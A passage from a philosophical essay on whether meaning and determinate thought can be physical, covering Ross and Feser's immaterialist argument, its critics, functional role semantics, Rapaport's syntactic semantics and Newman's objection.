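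McDowell's point is a good reply to the demand for an instruction that nobody could misread, but it doesn't explain why one person understands "plus" as addition while another, with different training, might not. Alexander Miller goes a little further. He takes it to be a basic fact about a person that they intend addition and not quaddition, but he thinks they have such intentions partly because they are human, and the usual training almost always leads humans to go on in the same way.

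Someone who holds this view can still be a materialist in the minimal sense that requires only supervenience. William Child distinguishes the view from a denial of supervenience, and Miller's remark about training suggests how meaning could be irreducible and still depend on physical facts. The view's weakness is that it gives no reason to believe in supervenience. If meaning addition is a state of its own kind, a materialist needs to explain why it always accompanies the same physical facts.

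Boghossian takes the further step in a 2015 paper, arguing from the finitude of our dispositions that, if meaning is determinate, it can't supervene on facts that don't already involve meaning. Hattiangadi has taken it more recently, arguing that intentionality doesn't supervene on the physical. If they are right, claims 1 and 2 conflict without any premise about syntax, and a materialist would have to accept some indeterminacy or give up materialism. But Boghossian's argument depends on his reply to Blackburn, which is much less convincing when applied to someone who adds one column at a time. The indeterminacy a materialist would have to accept may also be small. Someone means something fairly definite by "plus" if their use of it excludes every function that differs from addition in a sum anyone could ever do. James Ross thinks that isn't good enough, because when we add, we are *really*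 adding.

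## The argument that determinate thought is not wholly physical

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, James Ross (1992) turns the puzzles of Quine and Kripke into an argument against materialism. He agrees that physical facts leave open whether something adds or quadds. But he is certain that people add, so he drops claim 2, that materialism is true. His argument is short:

1. Some thinking, such as squaring a number or reasoning by modus ponens, is determinate. It has one definite form, to the exclusion of every rival form.
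2. No physical process is determinate in that way.
3. So such thinking is not wholly physical.

A process is determinate, in a sense unrelated to causal determinism, if there is a fact as to which form it has. Ross argues only that determinate thought is not wholly physical. He allows that a thought may need a physical medium, as a gesture needs a bodily movement, but claims that thinking is more than a physical process or a pattern among such processes.

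### One act that covers every case

Someone who adds 12 and 4 and writes 16 has written the square of 4 without squaring it. Ross says that squaring 4 means thinking in the form N × N = N², which settles the answer for every number, including numbers too long to say. He thinks the whole function is present in the single act, and that the answers only follow from it, as "the logical tail of the comet". A device that fetched each answer from an address in a sealed envelope could give the same outputs as addition without adding. A person who gets a sum wrong can still be adding, because what they are doing would have given the right answer without the slip.

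Ross argues in the same way about modus ponens. An argument of this form is valid because no argument of the form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross thinks that if someone's reasoning were indeterminate between modus ponens and a form that sometimes fails, it wouldn't be valid. So a single piece of reasoning must have a form that covers cases nobody will ever consider. He believes that all thinking is determinate in this way, but admits that this is harder to show outside logic and mathematics.

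### Why machines only simulate adding

To support the second premise, Ross describes a function that gives x + y if y is less than 10⁴⁰ years, and x + y + 1 otherwise. A machine's answers could distinguish this function from addition only after the conjectured end of the universe. Ross uses this only as an illustration, and says that even infinitely many outputs would not be enough, because two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones. To exclude every rival function, a machine would have to do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead.

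Kripke's sceptic infers from such examples that there is no fact about which function a machine computes. Ross infers that the machine isn't adding, because a process that fits several incompatible functions equally well realises none of them. He writes, "The machine adds the way puppets walk", and compares the machine to a flight simulator, which trains pilots but never flies. He says that machines process numerals, whereas people add numbers.

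Ross's best-known defender, the philosopher Edward Feser, makes a weaker claim about machines. The physicist Robert Oerter (2013), in *What Does Ross Say*, quotes Feser as saying that Ross doesn't deny that a pocket calculator is really adding. According to Feser, it adds because of its designers' intentions, and its physical properties alone wouldn't be enough. But Ross's article says that the machine "never adds". Feser's version is easier to believe and is strong enough for the argument.

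### Whether denying that we add defeats itself

A materialist could reply that people don't really add either, just as nobody draws a perfect triangle. Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical". Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, draws four objections to it from Ross's article. First, the reply is wildly implausible. Second, it conflicts with the existence of mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend. Third, it implies that no argument is ever really valid, including any argument for the reply itself. Fourth, people who deny that they add must know what adding would be, so they already have the kind of definite thought they say nobody has.

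Peter Dillard has resisted this conclusion, first in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) and then in a 2014 reply to Feser. In *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017), Feser reports two of Dillard's points about incoherence. The first is that whether a formal sentence follows from others doesn't depend on facts about human thinking. Feser agrees that the logical connections might still exist if thought were indeterminate, but says that nobody's reasoning would then definitely conform to them. The second, which comes from Quine, is that a materialist can say that people add, in a minimal sense, if their answers don't provoke "bizarreness reactions" such as blank stares. Feser replies that beginners in logic find some valid arguments bizarre, such as "If the sky is green, water is flammable; the sky is green; so water is flammable", and nod at some invalid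 ones, such as "If it's raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it's raining". He also objects that someone would have to interpret the stares.

Feser is right about the stares, and the charge of self-defeat is a strong objection to anyone who says that no thought has any definite meaning. It is much weaker against a materialist who accepts only a little indeterminacy, about remote functions like Ross's. Vague words show how this can be coherent. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but "some men are bald" is true wherever we draw the line. Similarly, "nobody's use of 'plus' excludes every rival" can be true whether "plus" stands for addition or for one of its remote rivals. The materialist can also distinguish addition from Ross's function. If "plus" stood for a slightly different function, then "the function that gives one more than plus for huge numbers"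 would also stand for a different function, and the two functions would still differ.

The worry about validity has a similar answer. Someone's reasoning might fit both modus ponens and a rule that matches it except when the premises are too long to read in a lifetime, and then allows any conclusion. But "If it's raining, the streets are wet; it's raining; so the streets are wet" can't lead from truth to falsehood, whichever rule we class it under. Every argument that people actually give, including the materialist's, would be as good as before. The materialist does give up Ross's claim that one act of reasoning settles cases that no one could ever reach. That claim is attractive, since most of us would say that we mean addition for *all* numbers. Denying it is surprising but doesn't seem self-defeating.

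### Reasoning rather than sensation

Most modern arguments against materialism start from what experiences feel like, or from the fact that mental states are about things. Feser thinks these features look immaterial only if we assume, as Descartes and other early modern philosophers did, that matter consists of colourless particles that aren't directed at anything. For Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the phosphorus in a match head is directed towards producing flame and a dog's desire is directed at its food, and both are entirely material. So Feser argues instead from our ability to form concepts, combine them into judgments, and reason from one judgment to another.

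He argues that a concept is not a mental image. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 1,002, or even from a circle, but we easily understand how they differ. A pattern of neurons in the shape of the figure would be as indeterminate as the picture. Feser adds an example from the philosopher John Haldane. Every triangle is a trilateral, a figure with three sides, and every trilateral is a triangle. So whatever causes someone to think of one is also an instance of the other, yet the concepts differ. This is a problem for theories that explain concepts only by what causes them, but less so for a materialist who also considers what people do with a concept, such as counting corners or counting sides.

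Feser follows Aquinas in holding that, in this life, people can't think without images or words, which are bodily, so he expects brain damage to impair thought. His view differs from Cartesian dualism, which treats the mind as a substance separate from the body. He compares a thought to a sentence. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so the proposition isn't identical to any ink or sound, but people need some such medium to convey it. In *Immaterial thought and embodied cognition* (2017), he says Ross's argument would still stand if abstract concepts turned out to be largely metaphors drawn from bodily experience. His view is therefore easier to reconcile with neuroscience, but it is still incompatible with materialism, because he thinks material processes are necessary but not sufficient for thought.

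An objection Robert Pasnau raised against Aquinas may also apply here. If Bob is thinking about a red sports car, it doesn't follow that his thought is red. Likewise, even if addition is perfectly definite, it doesn't follow that thoughts about addition are. Feser answers that Ross attributes determinacy to the thoughts as well as to what they are about. On Ross's view, the abstract form of modus ponens is determinate, and some of our thoughts are determinately *of* that form, so if the form can't be material, neither can those thoughts.

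But "determinate" seems to change its meaning in this reply. An abstract form is determinate in the sense of being exact, while a thought is determinate if there is a fact about which form it has. An inexact thing can have a definite relation to a particular object, as a blurred photograph can be of exactly one man. Perhaps no physical thing is definitely related to addition, but the inexactness of physical things isn't enough to show that.

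### What we can observe and what the physical facts fix

Dillard's main objection is that Ross's argument concerns only what we can know. Perhaps nobody could learn from the physical facts which function a person is computing, even though those facts determine it. He compares mitosis, in which a cell divides into two with the same chromosomes, to "schmitosis", which is the same for a very large number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Everything cells have done fits both descriptions, but there is still a fact about which process they are undergoing, and nothing immaterial is involved.

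Feser replies that the examples aren't parallel, because mitosis has no meaning. That is true, but Ross's own second premise is not limited to things with meanings. He says a falling body fits some rival function just as well as it fits the law physicists use. If a body can fall in a definite way despite this, the existence of a rival function doesn't show that a physical process is indefinite in itself. Ross can answer that cells and falling bodies have definite material structures without realising any abstract function. But then his argument depends on the first premise, that thinking realises such a function completely.

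Oerter distinguishes all the physical facts about a machine from the physical facts that someone knows about it at a given time. In a deterministic world, all the physical facts together determine what the machine would print for any input, including sums it never does. Oerter suspects that Ross means only the known facts, because Ross writes of the "discriminable features" of a process and of rival descriptions that are equally adequate to the evidence. Ross says explicitly that the indeterminacy is physical and logical, not just a matter of knowledge. But his example of two functions that diverge after the end of the universe doesn't establish this, because a machine's dispositions are also physical facts about it.

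The most recent defence of the argument avoids this difficulty. In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge*, Antonio Ramos-Díaz (2026) describes a wire that receives a series of voltage pulses and passes on the same number. It seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. But the wire can carry at most 10 pulses, and if it receives more it emits nothing. "Quidentity" is a function that returns numbers up to 10 unchanged and gives 0 for larger ones. The wire could be an identity device that fails on large numbers or a quidentity device that works perfectly. Physicists can explain why it emits nothing when it receives too many pulses, but Ramos-Díaz argues, as Kripke did about calculators, that no physical fact makes this a mistake.

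In this example we know exactly what the wire would do, and a question remains, so the argument isn't about ignorance. The remaining question is what the wire *ought* to do. Quidentity fits the wire's behaviour better than identity does, since only quidentity gives the right prediction for 11 pulses. A materialist can say that the wire, apart from its users, has no task at which it could succeed or fail.

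Ramos-Díaz also imagines taking the wire, unchanged, to a planet where everyone uses quidentity, and asks why their description of it should be wrong. He infers that the physical facts don't determine the wire's function. But he holds fixed only the facts about the wire itself, and materialism allows its function to depend on its surroundings too, as a banknote's does.

Ramos-Díaz can then ask which physical facts make the users mean one function. Brian Leftow raised the possibility that a brain's physical environment could likewise help determine what the brain leaves open. Feser answers that we can treat the person and the whole physical universe as one large machine. We couldn't tell from anything in it whether the person's next answer is a sum or a malfunction in something that quadds. Feser's answer amounts to the claim that no physical theory of error can succeed. Materialists have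 several such theories, some appealing to natural selection, and an argument about adding machines doesn't refute them in advance.

### Kripke's sceptic inside the mind

Kripke's sceptic considers mental facts as well as physical ones. So if the sceptic's reasoning shows that no physical fact determines what someone means, it seems to show that no mental fact does either.

Feser replies that the sceptic mostly considers sensations, images and behaviour, all of which Feser counts as bodily. These raise the puzzle because each could exist with a different meaning or none. He borrows a distinction from the scholastic philosopher John of St. Thomas between signs like smoke, which signifies fire but also has a chemistry of its own, and *formal signs*, which have no nature apart from being about what they are about. He takes concepts to be formal signs, so the sceptic can't suppose that the same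 concept might have meant something else. To show that formal signs exist, Feser appeals to much the same regress of interpretations as McDowell.

This is a good argument for states that have their meaning without interpretation, but it gives no reason to think they are immaterial. McDowell doesn't need immaterial acts to make it. If someone asks what makes an immaterial act one of adding rather than quadding, Feser can say only that being about addition is what the act *is*. A materialist might say the same about some physical state. Feser would object that a physical state always has other properties, such as a location, and so can't be nothing but a meaning. But it isn't clear why a state with other properties couldn't have its meaning essentially.

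Oerter objected that Ross's reasoning applies to Hilda, an imaginary woman who can add, just as much as to a computer. Feser answers in *Can machines beg the question* (2013) that both sides agree that a computer is purely physical but dispute whether Hilda is. Ross needs only the premise that Hilda engages in formal thinking to conclude, without circularity, that she isn't purely physical. However, Hilda's behaviour can't support the premise that her thinking is determinate, because a machine could behave the same way, so each of us has to rely on our own case. Dillard objects that we could then never know what others mean, or even whether we ourselves were adding yesterday. Feser reasonably replies that everyone faces the problem of other minds, and that we can remember yesterday's thoughts as well as yesterday's behaviour.

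### How an immaterial thought could move a hand

When Hilda writes 125, her neurons make her hand move. Dillard thinks Ross has opened an unbridgeable gulf between thinking and behaviour. Feser's answer uses Aristotle's idea that a thing has several kinds of cause. The material cause of a statue is its bronze, and the formal cause is its shape, which makes the bronze a statue without pushing it. Feser suggests that, in the same way, neural processes may be the material cause of a thought and the activity of the intellect its formal cause, so that the two belong to a single event.

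The comparison fails because the position of the bronze fixes the statue's shape, whereas on Ross's view the state of Hilda's neurons doesn't fix whether she is adding. We can therefore ask whether her hand would have written 125 without the immaterial part of the thought. If so, that part makes no difference to what she writes, a difficulty that some materialist theories of meaning share. If not, her neurons must sometimes do things that their physical causes don't explain, and Feser offers no evidence that they do. Ross admits that a calculator "reliably gets the results we do" by simulation alone. Presumably a brain could too, which would leave unexplained why the simulation in Hilda's brain always agrees with what she is thinking.

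### Experience as the source of meaning

Other philosophers agree that behaviour and computation do not determine meaning, but look to consciousness to determine it. On this view, called phenomenal intentionality, a thought is about something because of what it is like to have that thought. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the view in 2002 by claiming that thinking about rabbits is a different experience from thinking about undetached rabbit parts. Horgan and George Graham later argued that only such experience could make content determinate. Galen Strawson compares an English speaker and a French speaker who listen to the same news in French. They hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them.

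Defenders can answer Kripke's objection to special feelings much as Feser does for concepts, by saying that the experience has its content built in. It is harder to believe that experience is precise enough to settle what we mean. *Does cognitive phenomenology support dualism* argues that experiences of understanding, if they exist, strengthen the case against materialism. But its author admits to being unable to tell what it is like to understand "plus" from what it is like to understand "minus". So it's hard to see how the experience could exclude a function that differs from addition only after the end of the universe. There may be differences in experience that we can't detect, but relying on them removes much of the theory's attraction, which was that we already know the fact that settles what we mean.

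Phenomenal intentionality is materialist if the physical facts fix what people experience. It then keeps claim 2 and drops claim 3, that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic, because an experience is a physical fact of another kind. If two physically identical worlds could differ in what people experience, the view drops claim 2 instead. Strawson is hard to place because he calls himself a materialist, on the grounds that experience is itself physical, but thinks that physics doesn't describe its nature. He can therefore accept that the physical facts fix everything, but only if he counts as physical some facts that most materialists wouldn't.

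Philip Goff has argued for the dualist version with a variant of Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. Goff's Mary knows all the physical facts about what is inside someone's head, but still can't tell whether the person experiences "plus" as meaning plus or quus. *Does cognitive phenomenology support dualism* points out that the relevant facts might lie outside the head, and so gives Mary all the physical facts there are. The argument then rests on the intuition that she would still have something to learn. A materialist can reply, as Dillard did to Ross, that the physical facts can fix more than someone could work out from them.

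## Meaning as a role inside a system

A materialist who replies to Ross and Goff in this way still has to say which physical facts fix what someone means. One answer is that a word or thought means what it does because of how people use it, including what leads them to accept it, what they infer from it and how they act on it. If that pattern of use counts as syntax, this answer contradicts claim 4, that syntactic facts never fix meaning.

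### What belongs to a role

Philosophers call this view functional role semantics, or conceptual role semantics. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces it to Wittgenstein and to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who compared using a language to playing a game. Players enter the game by observing something, such as by seeing rain and thinking "It's raining". They move within it by inferring one sentence from another, and they leave it by acting, perhaps by fetching an umbrella. According to Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002), Sellars thought we use "'Rot' means red" to tell English speakers that "rot" does in German what "red" does in English. He denied that the sentence describes a relation between a German word and a colour.

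Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thoughts. On his view, a sentence gets its meaning from the thought people use it to express, and the thought gets its content from its role in a person's psychology.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes how such a role could consist of causes and effects. Suppose a brain contains the formula FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" if the formula tends to have effects like these:

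- Together with FELIX IS A CAT, it makes the brain write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- Together with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it makes the brain write FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
- Together with the question IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?, it starts a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

None of these conditions mentions what anything means. Block counts as part of a thought's role only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decision and the like. By analogy, the culinary role of herring includes their effects on dinner but not the amusement they may give to penguins. Happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, but that effect isn't part of their content.

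The view fits the way people learn some scientific words. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" except in terms of one another, and students learn them by solving problems with them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn noted that modern scientists can't understand the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston unless they learn the theory's vocabulary. Block attributes this to the lack of any modern term with the same role as the old ones.

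### The rules for "and"

Functional role semantics is most convincing for logical words. The rules for "and" let us infer "A and B" from A and B together, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". Suppose these rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Then "A and B" must be true when A and B are both true, by the first rule, and false when either is false, since otherwise we could infer a falsehood from a truth. So the rules determine exactly when "A and B" is true.

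This reasoning assumes that the rules preserve truth. If they preserved falsehood instead, the same rules would make the sign mean "or", because the compound sentence would be false exactly when both its parts were false. The same ambiguity arises with the gate that computes AND or OR depending on whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0. A defender of roles can resolve it by appealing to action. People act on the sentences they accept, so someone who accepts "The bridge is safe" will walk across it, which makes sense if accepting a sentence is taking it to be true. But the role then has to include action as well as rules for handling signs.

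The meaning of "or" is harder to fix. In 1943 Rudolf Carnap pointed out that if we counted only the sentences that logic alone can prove as true, and all others as false, every valid inference would still lead from truths to truths. But "It's raining or it's not raining" would be true while "It's raining" and "It's not raining" were both false, which is not how "or" works. Logicians can exclude this interpretation by adding rules about rejecting sentences, such as one to reject "A or B" if one rejects both A and B. So a rich enough set of rules seems to settle the meaning of logical words, provided that accepting a sentence amounts to taking it to be true.

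### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that rules don't always give a word a meaning. He invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. From A, one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", one may infer B. Someone who accepts that snow is white can therefore infer "Snow is white tonk the Moon is made of cheese", and then that the Moon is made of cheese. With "tonk" in the language, any sentence follows from any other. When A is true and B is false, no truth value for "A tonk B" fits both rules, because the first requires it to be true and the second requires it to be false.

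Nuel Belnap replied that we always define a new word by adding it to a system of inferences we already have. The word is acceptable only if it doesn't let us derive anything new among the sentences that don't contain it. "And" passes this test and "tonk" fails. The test is purely syntactic, since it concerns only what we can derive, so a defender of functional roles can use it without relying on truth or reference.

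Belnap's test works well for simple logical words but is too strict as a general condition on meaning. If we add a suitable notion of truth to the usual axioms of arithmetic, we can prove sentences about numbers that we couldn't prove before. So "true" fails Belnap's test, as "tonk" does, but mathematicians understand it well.

Belnap also saw that "tonk" might be harmless if deduction weren't transitive, that is, if B could follow from A and C from B without C following from A. Each of the two rules would then hold, but they couldn't be chained together. Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez (2025) report in *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk* that Roy Cook proved Belnap right in 2005, and they reach the result from a simpler assumption. So whether a word's rules cause trouble depends on the rest of the system, which makes it harder to locate the word's meaning in a few rules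 of its own.

### Whether two people can mean the same

The problem is worse for ordinary words, which don't come with a short list of rules. Block asks whether two people mean the same thing by "tiger" if only one of them infers "dangerous" from it, and whether the answer would change if they disagreed about "animal" instead. If we count only the inferences that define a word, and leave out facts such as that cats purr, then "cat" and "dog" end up with the same role, because too little is left to tell them apart.

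The alternative is to count every inference, which makes meaning *holistic*, so each word's meaning depends on all the others. In their 1992 book on holism, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that this rules out any workable psychology of meaning. No two people make all the same inferences, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word. People who seemed to disagree about tigers would only mean different things by "tiger". A law such as "thirsty people who believe there is water nearby look for it" could not apply to more than one person, because no two people would share the belief.

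Fodor and Lepore also argued that treating meanings as roles conflicts with *compositionality*, the principle that a phrase gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. Someone may think that rattling snakes are especially dangerous without thinking the same of rattling things or snakes in general. The phrase "rattling snake" then has a role that we can't work out from the roles of "rattling" and "snake".

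One reply is to count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning. Christopher Peacocke counts those that people find compelling without a further reason, and Paul Horwich counts the basic regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. The inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" then reflects a belief about snakes and is not part of what the phrase means. This works well for "and", but it is much less clear which inferences are basic for "tiger" or "Tuesday".

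Block prefers to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, just as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Fodor and Lepore object that two roles can be similar only if they have something in common. Two people's roles for "tiger" are similar if both infer "dangerous" from it, but they share that inference only if they mean the same, or nearly the same, by "dangerous". I think this is a strong objection if every link in a role leads to another word or thought. It is much weaker if some links lead outside the head, because two people who say "tiger" when they see tigers share a link to tigers as well as a vocabulary.

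### Putting the meanings into the system

Rapaport accepts holism and holds that "the more beliefs one has, the more each belief means". He gives the example of a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist. Unlike the doctor and the dentist, the patient can't connect the message with much else, and so doesn't understand it. Rapaport's model is Cassie, a computer program whose mind is a network of nodes, where each node's meaning is its place in the whole network.

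In the article that he wrote for the American Philosophical Association, Rapaport argues from this sort of picture that semantics is a kind of syntax:

1. Syntax concerns relations among the members of one set. Semantics concerns relations between two sets, the signs and their meanings.
2. A thinker deals with things only through internal representations of them. Hearing the word "hamburger" makes some neurons fire, and seeing a hamburger makes others fire.
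3. We can put both kinds of firing into a single set of markers.
4. The link between the word and its meaning was a relation between two sets. It is now a relation among the members of one set.
5. By the definition in step 1, the link is now syntactic. A computer that handles both kinds of marker therefore does semantics by doing syntax.

Rapaport thinks we usually understand one system by matching it with another that we already understand. For example, he explains his system of letters with subscripts by matching it with ordinary logic, which he can explain by matching it with states of affairs in the world. The chain must end, so we must understand its last system on its own terms, by getting used to it. He thinks all understanding ultimately rests on this.

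Steps 3 to 5 establish less than they seem to, because Searle's claim was about the signs alone, and merging them with their meanings doesn't show that the signs alone determine what they mean. Similarly, if we put cars and their owners into a single set, owning would be a relation among the members of that set, but we still couldn't find out who owned a car by examining the cars. The argument depends on Rapaport's wide sense of "syntax", which covers relations of any kind, and it doesn't affect claim 4 when "syntax" is used in the narrow sense.

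In step 2, Rapaport makes the more substantial claim that connections among markers *inside* a thinker are enough for understanding, whatever we call them. For example, he explains why "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms. We could say that both words stand for the same thing, but we could also point out that people can swap them almost anywhere, which is a fact about the words alone. This shows how a system could find out that two words mean the same thing, but not how it could know what either word means.

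### Helen Keller and the well

Rapaport's favourite case is Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in early childhood. In *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006), he argues that she was in a kind of Chinese Room until she connected the finger-spelled letters w-a-t-e-r with the water she felt at a well house. On his account, she connected one set of internal markers with another, which a computer could also do.

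The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle were using "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses. Searle's syntax is independent of what the signs mean, and Ford thought that Rapaport gave up this independence when he merged the signs with their meanings. Ford also argued that Keller's situation differed from that of the man in the room. Keller could feel the water, and the feeling already meant something to her. The man in the room gets only more Chinese symbols and has no chance to connect them with hamburgers or trees.

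Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, answers that merging the sets changes nothing except how we describe them. The words are related to one another as before, and no rule now depends on their meanings. He also says that the man in the room should receive input from cameras and other sensors, as in the robot reply, whose markers the system can link to the Chinese ones. Ford claims that the feeling of water was meaningful from the start, and Rapaport asks what could have made it so. If it got its meaning from other markers, we have to ask the same question about them, so the process must begin with markers that mean nothing yet. He thinks Searle's answer, that the brain's biology makes experience meaningful, explains nothing.

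Rapaport's demand for an explanation is fair, but Ford seems right about the thought experiment. Searle's original room contained only Chinese writing and rules, so adding camera signals changes the example. Searle considered this change too and said the man would still understand nothing. But the argument is then about whether sensors help, and no longer about symbols alone.

Rapaport also argues that neither people nor computers have access to meanings outside themselves. Since we do understand language, he concludes that internal connections must be enough for the only kind of understanding we can have. But a sign can be about something without having access to it. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing although it has no access to him, and a person's thought might likewise be about water partly because of where the thought came from. Rapaport's conclusion may hold for what understanding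 is like from the inside, which is his main interest, but it doesn't follow that reference depends only on what is inside. In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, Rapaport (2018) answers a later critic, Cem Bozşahin.

### Children, chemists and angels

*Meaningful*, a 2019 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, presents a popular version of the view. In the story, two children read an AI's story about boys splashing each other with water. One child says that the AI understands water, and the other says that it only knows how words go together. Two chemists overhear them, and one remarks that the children don't understand water either, because they know how it looks and feels but have never connected this with H₂O. Two angels then say much the same about the chemists. Finally God, alone in the highest heaven, admires the patterns produced by a cellular automaton,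 a grid of cells that change by simple rules.

In a comment below the story, Alexander accepted that we can correlate one system with another, but denied that we can ground one system, "purely formal and ungrounded", in another that is "the Real Thing". He thinks that language, sensations and chemistry are each internally consistent, and that parts of each match parts of the others. In his view, we can understand any of them on its own terms or in relation to another, but nobody is in a position to say that other people are just shuffling symbols.

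Several readers disagreed. Galle pointed out that the levels aren't equal, because even chemists get all their information about water through their senses, and water causes those sensations. Dedicating Ruckus argued that children and chemists have an idea of the thing itself, separate from the symbols for it, even if they don't understand the thing. VirgilKurkjian agreed that nobody understands "the real thing" but thought this beside the point, because children and chemists can answer questions about situations they have never met and about how things would be if the rules were different, which a system that only knows statistics can't do. JohnBuridan worried that without any grounding we would have no way to resist superstitions and conspiracy theories.

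VirgilKurkjian's objection is compatible with functional role semantics, because answering hypothetical questions is part of a rich role. Alexander could also accept Dedicating Ruckus's point and say that the idea of the thing itself is one more symbol. Galle's objection is more serious. As Alexander's story illustrates, people can talk about water without knowing the deepest facts about it. But if water causes the child's sensations, the child's thoughts are connected to water by more than a match between two patterns. If the match were the only connection, it would be far too easy to find.

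### Newman's objection

Large systems of signs seem to leave little doubt about what they describe. Carnap suggested that we could identify every station on an unlabelled railway map from the pattern of lines alone. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed in 1991 that if we replaced every term in a large computer database of everyday knowledge with a label such as G001, we could use our knowledge of the world to work out the original terms.

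The mathematician Max Newman had already found the weakness in this idea. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world outside our experience. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, begins by defining sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are related.

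One of his examples is a group of four people, each of whom knows exactly two of the others, so their acquaintances form a ring. Call them Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and pair them with the Moon, a teaspoon, Vienna and a violin. Let "linked" be the relation that holds between two of these objects exactly when the table has "yes" for that pair.

| People | Acquainted? | Objects | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
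| Ann and Ben | yes | the Moon and the teaspoon | yes |
| Ben and Cleo | yes | the teaspoon and Vienna | yes |
| Cleo and Dev | yes | Vienna and the violin | yes |
| Dev and Ann | yes | the violin and the Moon | yes |
| Ann and Cleo | no | the Moon and Vienna | no |
| Ben and Dev | no | the teaspoon and the violin | no |

The objects have the same structure as the group of friends. Any other four objects would do, since we can always define a relation by listing the pairs. So if all we know is that *some* relation gives a collection this structure, we know only that it has four members. A more complicated structure needs more objects, but we can define it the same way. Newman concluded that if we knew only the structure of the external world, we would know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

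If four markers in someone's brain form a ring and are about whatever has the same structure, they are about the four friends, but equally about the Moon, the teaspoon, Vienna and the violin. A mind with a million markers would have the same problem with any million things. Putnam's argument about swapping cats and cherries, made half a century later, is closely related.

Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his statements about structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that Russell conceded less than it seems. On Landini's reading, Russell took the problem to arise only if the world contains finitely many events, and his theory assumed infinitely many. That may rescue Russell's view of physics, but it doesn't help with the markers, because we can invent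 relations among infinitely many things too.

Newman himself noted that a claim about structure avoids triviality if it concerns "a given, definite, relation". Carnap's map is useful because we know that the lines stand for railway tracks. Lenat and Feigenbaum's readers can recover the missing names because they look for sensible relations among familiar things. This also protects part of functional role semantics from triviality. The links among brain states are causal, so a description of a functional role is a claim about what causes what, not just that some relation exists, and most collections of a million things don't fit it.

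But this gives us a definite relation only among the markers. To determine what they are about, we also need a definite relation in the world, or between the markers and the world. G. H. Merrill, replying to Putnam, argued that not every set of objects we can list corresponds to a physical property or relation. If we exclude contrived relations such as "linked", a system's structure narrows down what it is about much further. Lewis's natural properties have the same effect. In both cases, what the markers are about still depends on the world as well as on their relations to one another.

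Newman's objection doesn't apply to the rules for "and". That word doesn't refer to any object, so exchanging friends for teaspoons doesn't change its meaning. Functional role semantics therefore works best for words that don't refer to anything, and has the most difficulty with words that do, like "Vienna" and "tiger".

### Adding the outside world

Fodor objected that some computer-inspired versions of the theory confuse words with the things they stand for. He compared this to treating the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" as directions for finding the sentence in a library. Following those directions would lead only to more words, not to Napoleon. Block replied that a role is more than the words that have it, and that roles need not be the whole of meaning.

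Block defends a *two-factor theory*. One factor is the role a thought plays inside the head, and the other is its relation to the things it refers to, or the conditions under which it is true. Block illustrates the need for the inner factor with two beliefs he might have, "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Both are about the same man and are true in the same circumstances, but if Block thinks he is Napoleon, only the first will make him jump out of the way. The outer factor can distinguish two people who are alike inside but whose word "water" refers to different liquids, as in Putnam's story of Twin Earth.

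The outer factor makes holism less damaging. People who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous can still refer to the same animals. Fodor argued that roles can't explain how he and Helen Keller could both mean the same thing by "Water tastes great", because none of her thoughts were connected with sights or sounds. A two-factor theorist can say, as Fodor does, that they were talking about the same stuff. The outer factor also answers Newman's objection, if it is a definite relation and not just a match of structure.

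Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors, role and truth conditions. Nothing in the theory seems to prevent a sentence from having the role of "Water is greenish" while being true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that the theory doesn't have to restrict which roles go with which truth conditions. Anyone who believes in both can ask how they are connected, whether or not they are both parts of meaning. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't explain why a person who thinks "Water is greenish" usually behaves in ways that suit greenish water. It would be strange if this were a coincidence.

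Harman's theory avoids the question because it has only one factor. His roles extend beyond the skin to include what people see and handle, so tigers themselves are part of the role of "tiger". Block calls these "long-arm" roles, and calls roles that stop at the skin "short-arm". Long-arm roles are not syntactic in the narrow sense, so Harman's theory drops claim 3, that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic. The two-factor theory also drops claim 3 if its outer factor is physical.

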